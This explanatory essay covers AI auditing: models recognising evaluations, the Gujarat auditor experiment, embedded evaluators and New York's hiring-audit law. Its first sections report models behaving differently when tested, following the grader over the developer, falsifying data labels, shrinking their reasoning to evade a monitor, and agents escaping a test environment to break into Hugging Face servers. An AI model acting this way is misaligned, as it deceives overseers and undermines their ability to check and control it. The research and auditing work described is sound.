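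The effects were much larger for particular users. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own predictions fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points. An auditor who looked only at the average refusal rate would have missed almost all of this.

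Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison for Askell on 24 models from six families. Twenty-two were less confident with her than with an ordinary user, and the difference was significant for 16 of them. The person with the largest overall effect can differ between models. In a full run on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, it was the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Askell ranked 45th.

Newer models tended to mention recognising the user less often in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of its reasoning in these runs, and GLM-4.6 in 64%. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did so in under 2%, yet their behaviour still changed significantly. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception to the trend, mentioning the user in 63% of cases. An auditor who relied on reading the reasoning would have missed the effect in some of the newest models.

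The study doesn't show that Claude thought these users were auditors. In the main runs its reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation only 1.5% of the time, and a model might treat an AI researcher differently for other reasons. Zhong and colleagues also found no obvious harm in the situations they tested. They did show that a model can change its behaviour in response to a clue that has nothing to do with the task, and that tests using only invented names can miss this.

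### Training that favours the grader

The way companies train models may partly explain this behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often decides which outputs earn a reward. A model could learn to do what its developer wants, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, the two models behave identically. An audit would pass both, although the second might behave differently when nobody was grading it.

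To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards behaviour A and a developer that prefers behaviour B. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had nothing to imitate. The researchers then measured:

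gap = R(grader wants A, developer wants B) − R(grader wants B, developer wants A)

Here R is how often the copy does A. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the developer's. The documents have to describe the two sets of preferences as conflicting, because a model trained only on the grader's preferences might treat them as everyone's.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish the job only by breaking the promise. An earlier version broke it 40% of the time when, according to the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the job, and 24% when it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from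 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks involving harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the tendency to follow the grader also rose on average, though by differing amounts.

These figures come from one training run and don't describe the released o3, which had safety training. They still show that a model's honesty in a test can depend heavily on what it believes the tester rewards, and that more training of this kind can strengthen that dependence. The method is limited as an audit tool because some models recognised the set-up as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a trap and wrote the code the user preferred.

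### What the developers reported about their newest models

OpenAI looks for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning. Anthropic also examines the model's internal activity, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge counts the transcript if the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. The table gives some of the results.

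| Model | Test | Where the evidence came from | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's simulated coding work | Written reasoning | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's simulated coding work | Written reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's deception and sabotage tests | Written reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's deception and sabotage tests | Written reasoning | 41.1% |
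| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's automated audit | Internal activity | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audit | Internal activity | 43% |

The percentages can only be compared within the same test, but in each test the newer model showed more awareness. Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models.

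Apollo concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because Astra often wrote that it might be in an evaluation and Apollo had only three days for testing. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100.

OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from its staff. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra continue from there, while another model simulated the computer's responses. Astra's actions received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol's. After OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

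Removing the tasks where a model wrote that it suspected a test is the best answer any of these companies gives to the objection that a good result came from the model recognising the test. It isn't complete, because it leaves in the tasks where a model suspected a test without writing it down. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Six days after releasing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that readers should weigh the absence of failures against the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

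Awareness of being tested could also have made Astra look worse than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute gave it difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside projects in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nobody would be hurt, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. The institute was still investigating this.

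Anthropic's published risk rating is harder to connect to these findings. With Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, not evaluation awareness. It kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. According to cheema, Anthropic acknowledges that awareness lowers its confidence but gives little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, a reader can't tell whether the 43% should make the other results more or less worrying.

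### Small averages and rare violations

A model's average behaviour can be nearly the same in tests and in real use even when a rare behaviour is much more common in real use. Suppose the support agent discloses an address in one conversation in a million during tests and in one in 1,000 during real use. The two rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which few experiments on evaluation awareness could detect. At a million conversations a day, the shop would have about 1,000 disclosures a day instead of the one expected from the tests.

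An average effect also doesn't prove that violations are more common in real use. Zhong and colleagues measured confidence, grades and responses to borderline requests. A model may be 1.4 points less confident with AI researchers and still follow every safety constraint equally well with everyone.

How much recognition weakens a clean test result depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose the agent recognises 40% of an auditor's 3,000 test conversations and behaves perfectly in all of those. If the other 1,800 are a fair sample of real use, the upper limit on the violation rate rises only from 0.1% to about 0.17%. But the agent might recognise few of the conversations with ordinary customers and nearly all of those with a fake impostor, because the impostor's story is unconvincing. The clean result would then be almost no evidence of how the agent treats real impostors, whom the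 constraint is meant to stop.

The importance of a failure found in an audit depends partly on whether the model would behave the same way outside the audit, as Anthropic points out about its own automated searches. Auditors therefore can't solve the problem of models recognising tests by searching harder for failures.

### Realistic tests, real use and internal activity

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI checked the realism of its replayed tasks by showing a judge model the original and the replay and asking which was real. The judge chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% that would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test 9.6% of the time in the replays, compared with 0.76% for the reasoning in the original work. Some of that difference may come from the change of model, since several older models had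 done the original work.

Realistic tests also become harder to build as models improve, because each new model may notice flaws that its predecessor missed. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests removing details of specific tests and oversight methods from models' training text. This could make a known benchmark harder to recognise, but wouldn't hide an implausible customer or a server that responds strangely. Cam says the case for this so far relies heavily on intuition and that experiments are under way.

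Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors can't trust test environments alone and must also sample the model in real use, "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt was unconvinced by having people evaluate random samples of real interactions. "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen," he said.

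A sample of real conversations can show how often a support agent discloses addresses without anyone having to build a convincing test, but it can't show what an unreleased model will do, and it reveals violations only after they have happened. Auditors therefore need tests before release and samples afterwards, which can also reveal whether the tests were misleading. Replaying real tasks before release is a partial compromise, but it covers only the kinds of work that people have already given to older models.

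Chiodo's condition may also become harder to meet. OpenAI now monitors all tool use by Astra, whether it is working for customers or staff, so a well-informed model could reasonably expect to be monitored at any time. In one of OpenAI's experiments, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning sometimes led it to write much less, and it occasionally escaped detection by that monitor as a result.

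A model's written reasoning is useful when it mentions a test, but the lack of a mention proves little. OpenAI warns that a model's thinking about graders and oversight may not stay readable as training continues. Internal activity can reveal some of what the written reasoning leaves out. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor that found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of the training episodes it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, even though the model never mentioned a grader. Researchers also suppressed the internal pattern associated with graders in Claude Fable 5. The model's behaviour changed and its training scores fell, which is direct evidence that the pattern had been affecting what it did.

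That kind of intervention comes closest to what an auditor needs because it measures an effect instead of counting signs of suspicion. But it requires access to the model's internals, and suppressing one pattern may disturb others. Anthropic stated in December 2026 that tools for reading internal activity were not yet a primary line of defence. For now, an auditor could use them to decide which clean results to check again.

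### Measuring the effect on a real constraint

By comparing results from official audit channels with those from ordinary accounts, an auditor would detect special treatment of auditors but couldn't tell whether the model or the company was responsible. To isolate the model's role, the auditor would keep the software and instructions constant and change only whether the model recognises the interaction as an audit.

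With the support agent, the auditor could create dummy customers and have impostors request their addresses. Half of the requests, chosen at random, would go through the shop's live chat and half through a copy in a test environment. Some conversations in each half would include a line saying that the shop was testing identity checks. If the agent disclosed more addresses in live chat, and this difference disappeared when the line was included, the likely cause would be that the agent had recognised the test environment as a test. OpenAI has begun tracking how its models' behaviour differs between tests and real use, but outside auditors would need comparable access to check its figures.

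Researchers could check whether auditors would notice an agent that breaks the rule only outside tests by training some copies to do this and mixing them with copies that behave the same everywhere. Each auditor would see only the test results, the written reasoning or the internal activity, and would try to identify the copies trained to break the rule. If a method missed those copies or wrongly flagged many of the others, a clean audit based on it would not be a reason to trust the agent.

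Differences in the rate of rare violations would remain hard to detect. The auditor would need roughly 235,000 conversations in each setting to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of one in 10,000 from a rate of two in 10,000. That is more than four times the number of tasks in OpenAI's replay, and a shop could hardly send so many fake impostors through its live chat without the agent or its staff becoming suspicious.

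## Whether an auditor chosen and paid by the company can be independent

An auditor can run a sound test and still write a misleading report. Suppose the online shop hires a firm to audit its support agent, and the firm finds that the agent sometimes gives addresses to impostors. The firm wants the shop's business next year. It could state the finding plainly, describe it as a minor issue, or leave it out by arguing that the test impostors were unrealistic. Readers couldn't tell which the firm had done.

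### How auditors lose their independence

A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on audits in other industries. It reports that car owners who can pick their own inspector favour lenient ones, and that emissions-testing stations lose customers when they fail cars. Inspectors in that market therefore have a reason to be lenient even if nobody bribes them.

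Fees are a particular problem when the auditor hopes to sell the company something else. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing, and many people think Andersen's fear of losing the client contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. Causholli and colleagues found in 2014 that financial auditors did worse work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services later, but another study found that the hope of selling other services did not affect the independent reports that experts write for takeover targets.

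A company can also keep an honest auditor from finding a problem. The shop might pay for a test of its chat window and leave out email. An analysis of PricewaterhouseCoopers' monitoring found that the accounting firm's audits had missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. A company that controls publication can also withhold a report or quote only the flattering parts.

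Auditors leaving to work for developers is a special worry in AI because few people have the necessary skills. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Many of these auditors could work for a developer instead, probably for more money, and those who hope to do so have a reason not to offend a potential employer.

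Familiarity can make auditors lenient even if they have nothing to gain. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that monitors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. But an auditor who knows a company well also knows where to look, which may be why requiring auditors to rotate has had mixed results. One study found few benefits from changing the partner who leads a financial audit, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a change.

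### The Gujarat experiment

Most of these studies compare auditors who may have differed in other ways. The best causal evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator to change the terms on which auditors worked at randomly chosen plants.

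Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire an outside firm that visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the regulator. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (roughly $200), while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer from this gap that auditors often didn't take all the readings they reported.

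The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 followed a new system and the other 240 kept the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees on average |
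| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of them without warning |
| Whether accuracy affected pay | No | Yes, in the second year |

The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. If they chose readings independently, each with a 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsified ten readings would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them repeated. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

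To check audits under the old system, the colleges also took unannounced repeat readings at some of the plants still using it. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report compliance falsely, a reduction of about 80%, and the pollution readings they reported were 50% to 70% higher.

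Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found more truthful reporting under the new one. So the new system improved reporting by changing firms' incentives, not just by recruiting more honest people.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that their average pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

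### What carries over to AI

Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed or whether payment from a central pool would be enough by itself. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own in the second year, but that evidence doesn't come from random assignment.

They also argue that each part depends on the others. Repeat readings would achieve little if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. Without checks, an auditor could accept both the higher pay and a bribe.

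Under Gujarat's old rules, audit firms had to be certified, could stay with one client for only a limited time and could lose their licence. These are standard remedies for a conflict of interest, but plants could still buy a clean report. An AI law that relied on the same remedies could fail in the same way.

But the 29% figure doesn't apply to the nonprofits that evaluate frontier models. Gujarat's auditors competed on price to supply reports that neither they nor the companies expected to be accurate. The nonprofits depend on their reputation for careful work, and nobody has measured how often they soften a finding.

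Repeat readings would also work well in some AI audits. A second team could repeat a fifth of the tests on the shop's support agent, using dummy customers, as long as the shop hadn't changed the model in between. The method is much harder to apply when the conclusion depends on judgement. METR's October 2026 assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic relied on evidence that reasonable people could interpret in several ways, so two honest teams might reach different answers.

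Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and any of them could do the standard audit. Only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, so a lottery among them would keep sending the same people back to the same companies.

Finally, truthful reports reduced pollution because a regulator could act on them. But a company that volunteers for an AI audit may face no penalty for a bad result, as Facebook's civil-rights auditors discovered.

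### HireVue and pymetrics

Two companies that sell hiring software, HireVue and pymetrics, provided early examples of AI audits in which the audited company helped set the terms.

HireVue commissioned an audit from ORCAA, the firm founded by Cathy O'Neil. According to Raji and colleagues, HireVue controlled the audit's scope and publicized the results through its own public relations channels. Readers of the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so anyone who noticed that HireVue's publicity differed from the report would have had trouble saying so in public.

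Critics also argued that HireVue's fairness work drew attention to bias and away from privacy and whether the product worked. A hiring test that scored everyone at random would treat men and women equally but be useless to an employer. Audit-washing can happen without a false statement, because the auditor could be honest about bias and the company would still benefit from having chosen that question.

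Wilson and colleagues (2021) examined pymetrics in what they called a "cooperative audit", in which the company helped frame the questions. Raji and colleagues argue that this compromised the auditors' independence. Cooperation has an advantage, though, because a company knows where its system is complicated and can give auditors material that outsiders never see. The auditors could keep most of that advantage by asking the company for advice, deciding on the questions themselves, and publishing a list of any questions the company asked them to drop.

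Both cases show that payment is only part of the problem, though neither shows that the auditors reached a wrong conclusion. If an independent fund had paid ORCAA but HireVue had still controlled the scope and the publicity, most of the same objections would apply.

### Company-paid audits in other industries

Many established audit systems let the company choose and pay its auditor. Raji and colleagues compared thirteen US systems, covering subjects from children's toys to nursing homes. They looked at how each system selects its targets and protects independence, what auditors may see, what qualifications auditors need, and what happens after the audit.

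Ten of the systems use third parties. In six of these, including financial statements, organic food and children's products, the company selects and pays a private auditor. In the other four, including clinical trials and nursing homes, the regulator selects the auditors, who are public officials. Public inspectors tend to follow up complaints or signs of risk, because regulators lack the staff to visit everyone.

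In all six company-paid systems, an official body must accredit the auditor first. Only two, financial statements and California's greenhouse-gas reports, require rotation. Every third-party system also gives auditors some way to see confidential material. Audits of frontier AI use the same payment arrangement without these supports. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what evaluators inside a developer should see or how they should report it.

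Raji and colleagues conclude that an outside audit may be no different in practice from an internal one if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards. They want a regulator or accreditation body to choose auditors, or a central fund to pay them. They also propose an oversight board that could discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

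Such a board might make company payment safer. One study of the US board that inspects financial auditors' work found that the auditors it could inspect did better audits than those it couldn't, who mostly worked for foreign companies. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. But both suggest that auditors are more careful when somebody may check their work.

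### Who else could pay

**Company payment** is the easiest arrangement to start because it needs no new law or institution. Brundage and colleagues expect someone else to pay only from level 3 upwards. At lower levels, rules can limit the damage, and Illinois tries to do this by regulating auditors' fees and financial interests. Fixing the fee in advance and paying it whatever the result removes the temptation to favor the company to secure that fee. The auditor may still hope to be hired again, and removing that hope would take a single long appointment or a ban on reappointment.

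With pooled fees, every developer pays into a fund and the fund pays the auditors, so no auditor depends on pleasing one client. But there are only a few leading developers, and if they ran the fund, they could agree to keep out the strictest auditors. The fund would need managers whom the companies couldn't appoint or dismiss, and contributions that a company couldn't withhold after a bad report.

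**Assignment by a regulator** takes the choice of auditor away from the company, whoever pays. The company could, for example, pay a fixed fee to a firm the regulator picked. Gujarat's results support this arrangement more directly than any other, since a plant under the new system couldn't dismiss its auditor. The regulator would have to know enough about AI to match auditors to companies, and it could come under industry influence.

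Insurers could also hire the auditors. An insurer that covers harm from an AI product loses money if it relies on a lenient audit, so it has a reason to pay for an accurate one, but only for the losses it covers. If the shop's policy covered mistaken refunds but not injuries to customers, the insurer would care much more about the refunds than about the addresses. An insurer might also exclude catastrophes too large for it to pay for, which are the main concern with frontier models. A company can shop around for a lenient insurer as it can for a lenient auditor, though the insurer has to pay any claims that result from its leniency.

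Of these, assignment by a regulator, a fixed fee and some repeat testing have the best evidence. They suit products like the support agent, which many firms could audit and a second team could check. For frontier developers, a pool under public control seems more practical, because so few evaluators are qualified that the choice of auditor matters less than the auditor's freedom to report.

### Evaluators with desks at the company

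The most prominent current proposal relies more on giving auditors access than on changing how they are paid. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Since nobody would take a company's word that it had slowed down, he wants each frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. He also asks governments to make Anthropic's competitors match its commitment. He cites as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks, although those supervisors work for the regulator.

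Under his terms, as Krywko reports them, evaluators would see about as much as Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Chiodo called the proposal "extremely naive". He argued that auditors need to talk to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he also thinks auditors who have a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the set-up "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

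Chiodo's two points conflict, because conversations with staff are the most valuable part of inside access but also lead auditors to become friends with the people they audit. One compromise is to have the auditors inside the company collect evidence and a separate team, which never works there, write the conclusions. Rotating the inside team would also help, but the audit would lose people who have learned how the company works.

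Some redaction is justified, since an auditor who published a working method of attack would cause harm. Chiodo therefore goes too far in saying that a company that reserves the right to hold material back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards's objection is harder to answer. She expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", and the category of proprietary information is broad enough to prove her right. A company could remove the evidence for an unfavourable finding because it was commercially sensitive, leaving the finding unsupported.

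METR's work at Anthropic is an early test of auditor independence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from the company, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews.

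In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic allowed them to publish this disagreement. That is modest evidence of independence, since one disagreement can't show whether the evaluators were more lenient elsewhere.

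METR has other ties to the industry. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. Disclosure lets readers take the ties into account but doesn't weaken them. The field is so small that banning all such friendships might leave no qualified auditors.

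Accenture, the consulting company that Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator in September, has a more conventional conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

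In October, Anthropic stated that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic. But the research on cross-selling suggests that auditors can become lenient well before they depend on a client, because they want to keep a valuable relationship.

### OpenAI's dismissals and contact with METR

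Inside access also depends on whether employees feel safe talking to the auditor. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned contact with METR.

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate an incident disclosed in July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR published its report in late August. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) says the Wall Street Journal revealed on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed the researchers, and linked the dismissals to alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the researchers published an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

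Korbak's account is the most directly relevant to auditing. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. The researchers wrote that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and he believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

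OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly identify the information involved.

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who passes secrets to an outside organisation, even one it has invited in. It could also use a confidentiality policy to punish candour.

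The dismissals could affect future audits whichever side is right. The three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak in ways that used to be normal at OpenAI. An employee who has seen a colleague lose his job over contact with METR, and doesn't know what the colleague did wrong, may decide to tell an auditor only what the documents already contain. The auditor would get accurate answers but miss any problem that nobody had written down.

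Written rules would make this less likely. The company and the auditor could agree in advance which subjects staff may discuss, and staff could check doubtful cases with someone outside their own management. The company could also promise not to discipline anyone for a disclosure within those rules, and let an outside arbitrator decide disputed cases. OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research covers what Apollo may publish from conversations with staff, but limiting publication doesn't by itself protect the person who spoke.

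### An experiment on choice, payment and checking

Researchers could repeat the Gujarat experiment with companies that use ordinary AI products, such as hiring software and support agents. This time they would separately vary whether the company or a regulator chooses the auditor, whether the company or a pool pays, and whether a second team repeats some of the tests. A sample of 473, the number of plants in Gujarat, would leave only about 59 companies in each of the eight combinations, so the experiment would probably need many more.

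At the end, independent testers would secretly repeat a sample of tests in all eight groups and compare the results with what the auditors had reported. If auditors chosen and paid by the company were accurate even when nobody was checking them, the critics would have to give up their main claim. If they were accurate only when somebody repeated their tests, governments could keep the payment system and spend their money on repeat tests. If they were lenient in both cases, companies should lose the power to choose their auditors.

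There are too few frontier developers for such an experiment. Auditors could instead give a neutral body a copy of each report before the company sees it. The neutral body could then compare these drafts with the published versions to see whether redactions tend to make companies look safer. This comparison would miss an auditor who had softened the draft in advance. To detect that, a government could fund a second team with the same access to answer the same questions, and keep the two teams apart until both had filed their drafts. One disagreement would prove little, but if the company-funded team was more favourable in nearly every pair of drafts, its funding or its ties to the company would be the likely reason.

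## What happened when the law required audits

A company can avoid a strict auditor by not having an audit, so some legislators have made audits compulsory. Two of these laws have been in force long enough to show whether companies get audited and whether anything changes afterwards. New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, which published their first audit reports in late 2024.

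### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for a job or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have it independently audited every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. The employer is responsible for all three, although most employers lease the software from a vendor.

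The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. (If the tool gives scores, the auditor counts people who scored above the median.) As Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain, the impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women:

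impact ratio for women = 20% / 30% = 0.67

A ratio of 0.67 falls below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes 0.67 has met its duty as fully as one that publishes 1.0. It can keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Because the auditor has no standard to judge the ratio against, the work is closer to an evaluation than a compliance audit.

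A good ratio can also hide discrimination, because the rules let auditors combine data from several employers and jobs. Suppose a tool selects 30% of white and 15% of black applicants for engineering jobs, and 60% of white and 70% of black applicants for driving jobs. With 100 applicants from each group for each job, the ratio for black applicants is 0.5 in engineering but 0.94 in the combined data. A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role (reported in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

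### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched employers' websites in late 2023 as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one may need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a score, so they can't tell whether a missing report is a violation. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer without a report might use no such software, might have decided that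 the law doesn't cover it, or might have had an audit and kept the results private. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The fine for a violation is $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most about $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.67 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. In the reports the researchers found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. This is consistent with selective publication but doesn't establish how common it is.

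### What the published audits left out

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because each audit contains many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count toward the 53%. The later sample was also larger.

Missing information made many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the auditor left those people out. Suppose a tool selects 30% of white applicants and 27 of 100 black applicants, a ratio of 0.9, but 50 more applicants didn't state their race. If all 50 were black and the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for black applicants would be 27 of 150, or 18%, and the ratio would be 0.6. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios that the researchers could check might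 have been below 0.8. Under a milder assumption, that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% might have been.

Some audits barely examined the tool. When an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use test data, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores would show little difference between large groups, however biased the tool was. One auditor graded tools as "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor gave a failing grade.

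### Enforcement in New York

The city relies on complaints to find violations, but an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has little reason to complain. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

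The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which included interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. In 2026 it gained a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decision-making as one of his early priorities and warns employers to expect tougher investigations. The City Council has ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, through *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026).

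More staff should help the department catch employers that publish defective audits. To find employers that publish nothing, investigators would also have to learn how each one uses its software, which they can't do from a website.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

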